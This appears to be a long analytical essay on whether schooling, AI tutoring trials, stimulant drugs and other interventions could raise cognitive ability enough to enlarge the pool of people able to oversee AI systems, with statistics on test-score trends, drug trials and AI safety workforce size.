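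Poorer countries have much more to gain from schooling. *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood* followed children in Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa into adulthood. Those who reached a set level of schooling scored 9 to 16 IQ points higher as adults than those who did not, depending on country and sex. Schooling still predicted adult IQ after the researchers adjusted for childhood IQ and for height in early life, a rough sign of early nutrition. Some of the gap surely reflects family circumstances, and the childhood tests were imprecise. But if even a third of the gap is due to schooling, keeping children in school in these countries would raise average scores more than extending schooling further in Norway or the United States. As with reducing lead exposure, the largest gains in ability are available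 far from most of the companies that build advanced AI.

### Whether scores are rising or falling

The Flynn effect added about three IQ points per decade in the twentieth century without anyone planning it. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* lists better schooling among many proposed causes, along with nutrition, smaller families, less lead and greater familiarity with tests. If the rise had continued, every country would have gained a modest cognitive enhancement at no extra cost.

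The rise in test scores has reversed in several countries. The same Danish study cites reviews that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and in thirteen countries once researchers added more data. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes gains among Norwegian conscripts until the mid-1990s, then a sharp decline in arithmetic and vocabulary. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, particularly among the lowest scorers, and began to fall in the early 2000s. Some reports from the United States find a slower rise, and others find a fall.

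In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers born in different years and found the same rise, turning point and fall in scores within families. This ruled out suggestions that scores were falling because less able parents were having more children or because of immigration, since neither would cause a decline between brothers with the same parents. Something in young Norwegians' environment had changed, and a government could in principle change it back.

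What changed is much less clear. The review of Nordic military tests notes that young men now leave arithmetic to digital tools and that some of the tests' vocabulary is out of date. Not knowing an outdated word doesn't make a conscript less able. The review also cites a recent Norwegian study that attributes much of the movement in scores to changes in how the tests work and to people's abilities becoming more specialised. Outdated vocabulary is a poor explanation for the decline in Germany, though. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that secondary pupils' scores fell on a test of reasoning with figures, which needs no vocabulary, and checked that the test measured the same thing in each year.

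The earlier rise did not necessarily make people more able in general either. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) found that, among children aged 7 to 15, the size of the gain on a test was not related to how well that test reflects general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the tests became less closely related to one another. As with the finding about schooling in Scotland, people may get better at many particular things while their general ability hardly changes. The same doubt should apply to the decline, so a fall of a few points does not prove that Norwegians have become worse at judging unfamiliar problems.

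Results from schools are less ambiguous because they measure what people are supposed to learn. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, regularly tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics in a programme called PISA. In 2025 more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part. The OECD reports that the average score across its member countries has fallen since 2015 by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. The drop in mathematics equals just over a year of learning.

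PISA's designers set its scale so that 100 points equalled one standard deviation, so the fall in mathematics is about 0.2 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, a fall of that size would be about 3 points in ten years, close to the rate at which the Flynn effect used to raise scores. PISA scores are not IQ scores, and the students may reason as well as ever, but they were a year behind their predecessors in mathematics after the same time in school. A government that wants more able citizens might do better to recover that lost year of learning than to add a year of schooling.

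The distribution of scores matters too. In the 2025 results, 20% of students in OECD countries were low performers in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) describes students at the basic level in science as able to read evidence and judge simple claims. Students at the top two levels can criticise methods and justify decisions in uncertain or unfamiliar contexts, which is close to what reviewing an AI system requires. The gap between rich and poor students narrowed after 2022 only because rich students did worse, and many future researchers come from that group.

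The decline is not universal. For example, science scores rose in the United Kingdom and Türkiye, and Türkiye also increased its share of top performers. OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores fell by 8 points in non-OECD countries, far less than in OECD countries.

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, found that average literacy among adults had also stagnated or fallen over roughly a decade in every country with comparable results except Finland and Denmark, where it rose. A modest enhancement programme in a rich country would therefore start from a flat or falling baseline, and the first few points it added might only hold scores steady.

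### AI tutors

Even if years of schooling can hardly increase, teaching might improve, and AI tutors are the newest attempt to improve it. One-on-one human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. An AI tutor costs very little per conversation, but trials published in 2026 had conflicting results on how well AI tutoring works.

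The most encouraging result from a school comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson, and students worked in pairs. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

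Google converts the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large for eight weeks because students in poorer countries typically learn only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, by this reckoning. The gain was also unequal, at about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 for a student who started equally far below.

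*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over two school years, children who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and could ask its AI tutor for hints. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per year. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI imply about the same gain per hour of practice, so the tutor may have contributed nothing. The children messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The programme cost about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain was good value.

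In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their courses in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, but the evidence for it was weaker. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, so the assistant may have replaced work that would have taught them something.

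Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. This is a serious problem because, if the assistant harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by nearly 2 standard deviations (0.29 divided by 0.15) to produce the average effect. That is hard to believe of a chatbot that many of them opened once. Access might also have harmed non-users, for example if instructors changed how they taught. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or grading are at least as likely an explanation. At the end of term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer, while for the rest it just gave the answer.

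A larger university trial points the other way. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes would get them first. They tested students in supervised exams without AI and compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes. This comparison removes much of the variation between instructors that makes the Maryland result harder to interpret. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The team decided only after the trial began to drop ten classes whose exams did not reliably exclude AI, which was sensible, but deciding that late can affect the result.

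| Trial | Who took part | Effect (standard deviations) | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 1,763 school students in Sierra Leone | +0.26 | Mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Children behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee schools | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | Mathematics test |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 students at one university | −0.29 to −0.37 | Course grades |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | +0.26 to +0.32 | Supervised exams |

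The conflict looks smaller when we consider how students used the tools. Scores rose most where a teacher built the tool into lessons, and least where students had it alongside their exercises but didn't use it. Students who do talk to an AI tutor can learn a good deal. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school.

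None of these trials measured general cognitive ability, so converting their results to IQ points would be a mistake. They also haven't followed students long enough to show that the knowledge lasts, as the Norwegian and Scottish studies did for schooling. AI tutors may well be a cheap way to teach future reviewers statistics or programming, but there is no evidence yet that they make people better at solving problems they haven't been taught to solve.

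Most students don't use AI under trial conditions. Some 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots for learning at least weekly, according to OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, and a chatbot will usually give the answer if asked. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in the exam that followed. A version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. Chatbots could therefore raise or lower how much the next generation knows, depending largely on whether students use them for practice or as a substitute for it.

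## Gains from drugs

Drugs can act within about ninety minutes on adults who already oversee AI, whereas nutrition and schooling do most for children, who are years away from doing that work. The best-studied candidates are modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which they prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In healthy, rested adults, these drugs raise test scores by an average of 0 to about 3 IQ points, and only while the drug lasts. Most of that gain seems to come from being more awake and more willing to keep working, which helps with some kinds of checking and may hinder others.

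### Wakefulness, motivation and reasoning

Nerve cells release chemical messengers and then pump them back in. Methylphenidate blocks the pump for dopamine, a messenger involved in reward and motivation, and, more weakly, the pump for noradrenaline, which promotes alertness. Both messengers therefore stay active longer. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes cells release extra dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine pump too, but Bowman, Coghill and colleagues note in *Not so smart?* (2023) that its wider effects on the brain have been much harder to determine.

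It isn't clear that any of this makes people better at reasoning. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 337 American children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The two groups differed in brain regions linked to wakefulness and expected rewards, but not measurably in attention networks. The brains of children who had taken a stimulant looked much like those of children who had slept longer. Taking a stimulant was associated with better scores on mental tests in children with ADHD and better school grades in children who slept little, but only with faster reactions in well-rested children without ADHD. Because doctors had not prescribed the drugs at random, the team also scanned five healthy adults with and without methylphenidate. They found the same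 main changes in the brain, but an experiment on five adults can't confirm the results on tests and grades.

Stimulants could help people oversee AI by postponing boredom, without improving their judgement of difficult cases. Much of the work is monotonous, because someone has to read logs in which nearly every line is harmless. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, cites research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous work such as mathematical exercises. Similarly, a stimulant might keep an accountant reading carefully through 400 pages of invoices when she would otherwise start skimming at page 250, but it won't help her see through a fraud that she could not have understood when fresh.

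### Average effects in rested adults

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that tested healthy, rested adults shortly after they took one of the three drugs or a placebo. The table gives the statistically significant effects, converted to the IQ scale.

| Drug | Type of task | Effect size | Equivalent in IQ points |
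| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modafinil | All tasks | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Modafinil | Updating memory (replacing old items with new ones) | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| Methylphenidate | All tasks | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| Methylphenidate | Recall | 0.43 | 6.5 |
| Methylphenidate | Sustained attention | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| Methylphenidate | Inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response) | 0.27 | 4.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | All tasks | None found | None found |

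The tests covered memory, attention and mental control, and Roberts and colleagues did not analyse reasoning separately, so the last column does not show a rise in IQ. The gains end when the drug wears off, so a reviewer who took methylphenidate only on working days would need about 9,000 doses to keep her 3 points through a forty-year career. Nobody knows whether the drug would stay as effective over that time.

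Other reviews of modafinil disagree about how promising it is. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 trials of single doses and found an effect of 0.10, or 1.5 points, with a confidence interval that makes an effect above about 2.3 points unlikely. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, were more favourable. They argued that researchers designed many of the usual tests to detect problems in ill people, and that modafinil helped healthy people more consistently on more complex tests. In a few of the studies they reviewed, however, it impaired divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. People reviewing an AI system need this ability to imagine how the system might fail.

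If the benefit doesn't show up in simple tests, it should appear in tests of reasoning. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 48 healthy young men took a demanding reasoning test, completing patterns of geometrical figures. Sixteen men took methylphenidate, sixteen modafinil and sixteen caffeine, and every man also took a placebo on another day. The men got 74% of answers right with methylphenidate, against 68% with the placebo. With modafinil they got 66%, against 71%, and with caffeine 64%, against 68%. All three differences could easily be chance. Methylphenidate did help men remember words a day later (about 21 of 72, against 14), and caffeine shortened their reaction time by 3%. The groups were too small to detect effects of the size that Roberts and colleagues report, so the trial rules out only large gains in reasoning.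 Most of the men had high intelligence scores, so the results are a better guide to AI reviewers than to the public.

Remembering more words doesn't necessarily mean learning more from a text. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. They scored 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 points out of 72, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the title is a little too strong for a study this small. The group that took the drug before the exam scored 3.1 points more than the placebo group, or about 0.36 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of methylphenidate in the pooled studies. Detecting that average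 effect reliably would take about 350 students per group, and this study had about 25.

### Packing a knapsack

Bowman and colleagues chose the knapsack problem, a task that is hard even for a clear-headed person. The person is given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pick the combination with the highest total value that stays within a weight limit.

For example, suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. A camera weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £12, and two radios weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £9 each. The camera has the most value per kilogram, so the obvious rule is to pack it first, but then neither radio fits and the total is £12. Packing both radios instead gives £18. With 12 items, as in the experiment's harder problems, there are 4,096 possible combinations, which is too many to try at random, so people need a system.

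Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 each visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. Each participant took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per visit and in varying order, so the researchers could compare each person's performance across all four. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which capsule was which. At each visit, the participants attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

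The drugs made people try harder but did not improve their results. With methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest with the placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack more often, by about six moves per attempt with methylphenidate and seven with dextroamphetamine. The increases with modafinil were smaller and could be chance. Participants found the best solution in about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not change that share significantly, but the average value they packed fell slightly. Productivity, which Bowman and colleagues define as the average gain in value per move, fell with all three drugs. Participants' first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

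People with above-average productivity on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. Kay and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a similar pattern, in which weak performers improved most on stimulants and strong performers stayed the same or got worse. If that holds for reviewing, a drug could raise a population's average performance and still make its best reviewers worse. AI companies and government agencies presumably choose reviewers who are good at the work, so the effect on strong performers matters most to them.

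One reason to be cautious about this reversal is that it concerns the value gained per move, and a person can make many wasteful moves and still reach the right answer. Some of it may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with a lucky score to do less well next time. Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because they randomised the order of the drugs, but a lucky score on placebo overstates a person's ability whichever visit it falls on. A better argument against it is that luck alone would leave people's placebo and drug results uncorrelated, whereas the correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate also tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is more puzzling because the two drugs act in much the same way. With 40 participants, that may mean the estimates for individuals are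 unreliable. The volunteers had also never used such drugs before and took fairly high doses, so regular users might respond differently.

### Chess against the clock

Stimulants look somewhat better in chess, which also demands systematic thought. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) recruited 39 male players with an average IQ of 127, according to Quartz, and an average Elo chess rating of about 1700. On four days each man took two doses of modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to his level.

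All three drugs slowed the players down. Learning & the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* reports that players averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game with the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds with the placebo. More players therefore ran out of time and lost, and none of the drugs improved results over all 3,059 games. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, modafinil and methylphenidate raised scores. Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* presents this as the first demonstration that stimulants can improve such complex thinking, at least in players who manage their time.

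That conclusion holds only if leaving out the games lost on time did not bias the comparison. Players are more likely to run out of time in complicated positions, which they might have lost anyway. If the drugs pushed more of those games over the time limit, the remaining games would include fewer hard ones, and the scores would look better even if nobody played better. Franke and colleagues also found a benefit when they kept all the games and adjusted for how long each one lasted, but the drugs changed the length of the games, so this adjustment could also bias the result. In *Doping im Schachsport*, a German review of doping in chess, Wessendorf (2026) credits the drugs with 3.1% to 5.9% more wins, or up to half a point in a nine-round tournament. Since the trial found no gain across all games, that figure probably leaves out the losses on time.

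Time pressure can't explain why the same drugs failed to help with the knapsack problem, because the four-minute limit cut off only about 1% of attempts. Perhaps experienced chess players have good methods and play better when they apply them for longer, while people new to a puzzle just try more combinations. If so, stimulants might help reviewers with familiar kinds of code, but not help, or even make their reviews worse, when the kind of system is new to everyone.

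If the pharmacist who checks 200 prescriptions a day slowed down as much as the chess players did, she would check only about 158. She would have to catch considerably more errors per prescription to make up for the 42 she didn't check.

### People who are short of sleep

AI systems run through the night, so some of the people who oversee them will have to work at night too. An engineer who gets an alarm at four in the morning, after 20 hours awake, has much more to gain from a stimulant than a rested colleague.

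In *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled seven randomised trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived soldiers and other military staff. The effect size was 0.73 for alertness and reactions, 0.54 for complex thinking such as logical reasoning, and 0.45 for military tasks. On the IQ scale these would be about 11, 8 and 7 points, but the comparison is with equally tired people who took a placebo. Caffeine restored some of the performance lost to lack of sleep, and it improved speed more than accuracy. In one of the trials, tired Canadian riflemen engaged targets as fast as usual after caffeine, but their aim did not improve. The trials were small, with 20 to 32 people each, and Wang and colleagues rated only one as having a low risk of bias.

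Modafinil also works better in tired people. *Sleep deprivation*, a June 2026 review, cites a study in which 400 milligrams clearly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. But that review and *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, a 2022 review, both report that repeated doses may not stop performance from getting worse as sleep loss accumulates. A pill might get an engineer through one bad night, but for regular night work a company would do better to hand over to a rested colleague in another time zone.

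Even people who work by day are often tired. Kay and colleagues note that about half of adults don't get enough sleep, and that sleeping longer would bring some of the same benefits as a stimulant. Most reviewers probably take caffeine already, so how well they check AI work today already reflects any benefit from it. Wessendorf thinks higher doses of caffeine work about as well in healthy people as prescription stimulants. If so, a coffee drinker who switches to modafinil may gain less than the trials suggest, because the trials compared modafinil with a placebo.

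### Creatine and newer products

Creatine, a substance in meat and fish that athletes take for their muscles, has also become popular as a brain supplement. It is thought to help nerve cells restore their energy supply during hard mental work. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 trials with 492 participants. A January 2026 review, *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, reports that this analysis found an effect of 0.31 on memory but none on overall cognitive function.

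Even the gain in memory is doubtful. *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) is a review by a European Food Safety Authority panel, prompted by a company's request to advertise creatine in the European Union as good for cognitive function. The panel criticised Xu and colleagues for combining several related tests from the same people as if they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The largest trial the panel considered gave 123 healthy adults 5 grams a day for six weeks and found no significant effect on abstract reasoning, working memory or eight other tasks. One study reported better working memory after 36 hours without sleep, but it had only 20 participants and no description of how they were assigned to groups. The panel concluded that the evidence did not establish that creatine improves cognitive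 function.

*Sleep deprivation* describes a new way of delivering modafinil, a patch of tiny needles that kept blood levels steadier than tablets did and improved the performance of sleep-deprived mice. Steadier levels might suit a long shift, but modafinil still adds only 1 or 2 points in rested people.

### Side effects and false confidence

Stimulants commonly raise the heart rate and blood pressure and make it harder to sleep. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, three or possibly four of the 32 men who took methylphenidate or modafinil had trouble sleeping that night. Since lack of sleep impairs thinking, a reviewer who works better one afternoon on a stimulant may work worse the next morning. Wessendorf adds that stimulants cause psychosis in very rare cases, and that one study linked them to sudden unexplained deaths. Methylphenidate and amphetamines can also cause dependence.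 The evidence is less clear for modafinil. *Sleep deprivation* reports no signs of dependence after long-term use, but also lists a potential for abuse.

False confidence may be the worst side effect for oversight. Kay and colleagues cite research in which high performers on stimulants wrongly believed they had improved, and *Sleep deprivation* gives a similar warning about tired people who take modafinil repeatedly. A reviewer who knows she is tired can ask a colleague to check her work, but if a drug makes her feel sharp, she may approve a dangerous system without asking anyone.

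*Beyond attention* (2026) cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their thinking, up from 5% in 2015. Even if those figures held for the whole population and every new user gained methylphenidate's full 3 points every day, the average would have risen by only about 0.3 points.

Long-term trials in healthy people are lacking, so the effect of regular use could be larger or smaller than the measured effect. The studies that Roberts and colleagues pooled measured performance soon after a dose, which is weak evidence about people who take the drug every working day for years. Their bodies might get used to it, or they might sleep a little less each night without noticing. Kay and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether stimulant users sleep less and how the lost sleep affects them.

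## From a higher average to more able overseers

People hired to search advanced AI systems for flaws tend to have above-average cognitive ability, so the effect of nutrition, schooling and drugs on oversight depends on how they change the upper tail, the small share of a population that scores far above average. A small rise in the average can greatly enlarge this tail, provided that people near the top gain too. But so few people oversee AI for a living that a lack of talent in the population is probably not what limits their number.

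### A small shift at the top of the curve

If scores follow a bell curve, one formula gives the share of people above any threshold:

share above threshold = 1 − Φ((threshold − average) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the share of people who score below the point z standard deviations above the average. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 145 is 3 standard deviations above the average, and 0.135% of people exceed it. If everyone gains 3 points, 145 is 2.8 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.256% of people exceed it, which is 89% more. The additional people are those who used to score between 142 and 145. They were almost as numerous as everyone above 145 because the curve falls steeply in that range.

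| Threshold (IQ) | People above it per million, average 100 | After everyone gains 3 points | After everyone gains 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 115 | 158,700 | 211,900 (+34%) | 252,500 (+59%) |
| 130 | 22,750 | 35,930 (+58%) | 47,790 (+110%) |
| 145 | 1,350 | 2,555 (+89%) | 3,830 (+184%) |
| 160 | 32 | 72 (+128%) | 123 (+288%) |

The threshold of 145 is only an example, since nobody has established what score an overseer needs. The lower rows are also less reliable than they look, because a test maker who sets the scale with a sample of 2,000 people will find about three above 145, too few to show whether the real curve has the shape the formula assumes.

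### When only some people gain

Real programmes rarely reach everyone. Suppose a quarter of a country's people are short of iodine and average 92, while the rest average 102.67, so that the country as a whole averages 100. Each group has a standard deviation of 15. Out of every million people, about 1,840 score above 145, and only about 50 of them come from the deficient quarter. (The total is higher than in the table because most people in this country belong to a group that averages above 100.)

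A programme now raises the deficient quarter by 8 points. The number of people in that group who score above 145 rises more than sixfold, from about 50 to nearly 340. But the national total rises by only 16%, to about 2,130, because most people above 145 come from the group that gained nothing. If everyone had gained 2 points instead, which would raise the national average by the same amount, the total would have risen by 51%, to about 2,770.

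A programme can even raise the average without adding anybody at the top. If low scorers gain most, the average might rise to 103 while the standard deviation shrinks to 14. A score of 145 is then 42 points above the average, which is still 3 standard deviations.

Longer compulsory schooling probably comes close to this case, since it mainly affects pupils who would have left early. Iodine deficiency, by contrast, depends on soil and diet, so in a deficient district it should lower the scores of the cleverest children as well as the rest. The studies of iodised salt and Norway's school reform estimated average effects on the people these measures reached, so they don't show how much the most able of those people gained.

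Reducing lead exposure comes closest to raising everyone's IQ by the same amount. The curve relating blood lead to IQ is logarithmic, so cutting every child's blood lead by the same percentage raises every child's IQ by the same number of points. Lead lowered the IQ of Americans born in the late 1960s by an average of 5.9 points. If they all lost the same amount, the share of them above 145 would have been almost four times as large without lead. Today, removing lead for the few American children who still have more than 5 µg/dL in their blood would raise the share above 145 by less than 1%.

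The best direct evidence on the top of the distribution comes from the Flynn effect. In *The Flynn effect puzzle*, Wai and Putallaz (2011) analysed about 1.7 million scores from American pupils who took the SAT, ACT and EXPLORE tests between 1981 and 2010. Most were about 12 and took university entrance exams years early, because harder exams can distinguish between able children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age. Scores in the top 5% rose about as fast as those in the general population. The 12-year-olds of 1981 belonged to the generation with the highest blood lead levels, so falling lead exposure may have caused part of the rise, though better teaching or more practice could also explain it.

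This result weakens the argument that broad improvements help only the lowest scorers. However, it is weak evidence about the very highest scorers, because the top 5% begins at an IQ of about 125 and fewer than 3 in 100 of that group would score above 145. In Denmark, by contrast, the lowest scorers gained the most.

### How few overseers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time in AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. The numbers are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and a good deal of guesswork. A commenter on the post noted that past figures kept being too low and suggested that the true number might be 50% higher, or even double. The count also leaves out engineers who work on safety only some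 of the time. But Olson (2026) describes a similar scale in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Government teams are small too. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. Yet in an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the world's largest team devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the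 British budget, and has no permanent leader. In the 2025 count, the American centre had 10 people and the European AI Office had 50.

Suppose the number of specialist overseers worldwide has since reached 3,000, which is a generous estimate. The United States has about 265 million adults, and if IQ is normally distributed, about 360,000 of them would score above 145. That is 120 for every specialist overseer in the world. Some are retired and most have no interest in computers, but employers could still fill every existing post many times over without raising anyone's intelligence.

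The main limits on the number of overseers arise after people become able to do the work. A person has to hear of the work, want it, train for it, accept the pay and get permission to do it. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Others cannot fully use what they know. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes promotion rules that frustrate staff, and security clearance rules that keep experts who haven't lived in the country for long out of classified discussions. Raising every British child's IQ by 3 points would not change these rules.

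An employer that has money and wants more staff can grow quickly even when the supply of clever people has not. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to 8,000 within the year. Those 3,500 new employees would outnumber the people in the 2025 safety count by three to one, although many would work in sales or product development.

Even if the number of posts is fixed, a larger supply of able people could raise the ability of those who fill them. Suppose employers in the country with the iodine-deficient quarter always hire the same number of people from the very top, which before the programme means everyone with an IQ above 145. After the programme, they could raise their cut-off to about 145.7. If everyone in the country had gained 2 points instead, they could raise it to 147. No employer hires strictly in order of IQ, but research jobs do select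 heavily for ability. *Invisible Geniuses*, by Agarwal and Gaule, mentions reports that physicists with doctorates have an average IQ of about 140. A 2-point rise in the national average may raise the IQ of people hired from that range by less than one point, depending on who gained.

### Finding talent and creating it

If talent is already plentiful, finding more of it might achieve as much as creating it. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patents to tax records and, for children in New York City, to school test scores. Among children in the top 5% in mathematics at about age eight, those from the richest fifth of families were more than twice as likely to become inventors as the others. Differences in those early scores explained less than a third of the overall gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

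The New York data contain only 452 inventors, and a test at age eight misses some of what makes a good inventor, so undetected ability could account for part of the gap. Bell and colleagues therefore looked at what people invented. Children of inventors were nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, which might be due to their genes. But nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in the same narrow class of technology as their fathers, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most similar other class. An inherited talent for amplifiers, for example, would extend to closely related circuits, so the difference must come largely from growing up around the work.

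Where children grow up matters, as well as who their parents are. The researchers estimate that moving a child from an area with few inventors, such as New Orleans, to one with many, such as Austin, raises the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%. A revised summary of the work by Bell and colleagues attributes such effects more to role models or networks than to the general quality of schools. If so, better education alone would not bring children from areas with few inventors into research. AI oversight is a young and tiny field, so hardly any children grow up near someone who works in it.

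If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have four times as many inventors. That is much more than the 89% increase from giving everyone 3 points. But it is an upper limit that assumes the groups differ only in opportunity, and no known programme could come near it. Patents are also an imperfect measure of skill at oversight, which involves finding faults in other people's inventions.

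Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied the extreme upper tail of mathematical ability by following 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. This supports the case for creating talent, because differences in ability still seem to matter among exceptional people. But some of the relationship may reflect practice or a love of mathematics, which iodine would not provide.

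The same data also support efforts to find talent. Among participants with equal scores, those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. The participants from low-income countries may have trained harder to reach the same score, or cared more about university admission than about mathematics. They might have done valuable work elsewhere, but among medallists Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that they were more likely to have jobs in other academic fields or visible posts in industry.

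Closing the gap for everyone from low- and middle-income countries would raise the whole group's publications by about 10% and citations by 17%. The gain is modest because these teenagers had already overcome most of the obstacles. More talent is probably lost among those who never entered a competition. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals, though this comparison exaggerates how unevenly the world discovers talent because each country may send at most six competitors. India and China together can send twelve, while two dozen small rich countries can send 144.

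Finding talent has the advantage that some talented people are already known. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang point out in *Finding Young Einsteins* that the international science Olympiads produce about 1,000 medallists a year and that a medal is a strong sign of scientific talent. If 5% of them eventually chose to work in AI oversight, each year's medallists would supply 50 overseers, equal to half the British institute's staff by the newspaper's count. Scholarships for them would be cheap. Agarwal and Gaule warn that improving universities in poor countries, which might help many more people, could cost much more.

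### What a larger pool could add

The best argument for including enhancement is that it can also work together with recruitment. Another fall in blood lead like the one after the end of leaded petrol would give the roughly 124 million children born each year in poorer countries 1.0 to 1.8 IQ points each. If every child gained the same amount, the share scoring more than 3 standard deviations above the old local average would rise by 24% to 47%, adding 40,000 to 80,000 such children to each year's births. If only one in a thousand of these additional children became an overseer, 20 years of births would supply 800 to 1,600 more overseers, which could double the workforce in the 2025 count.

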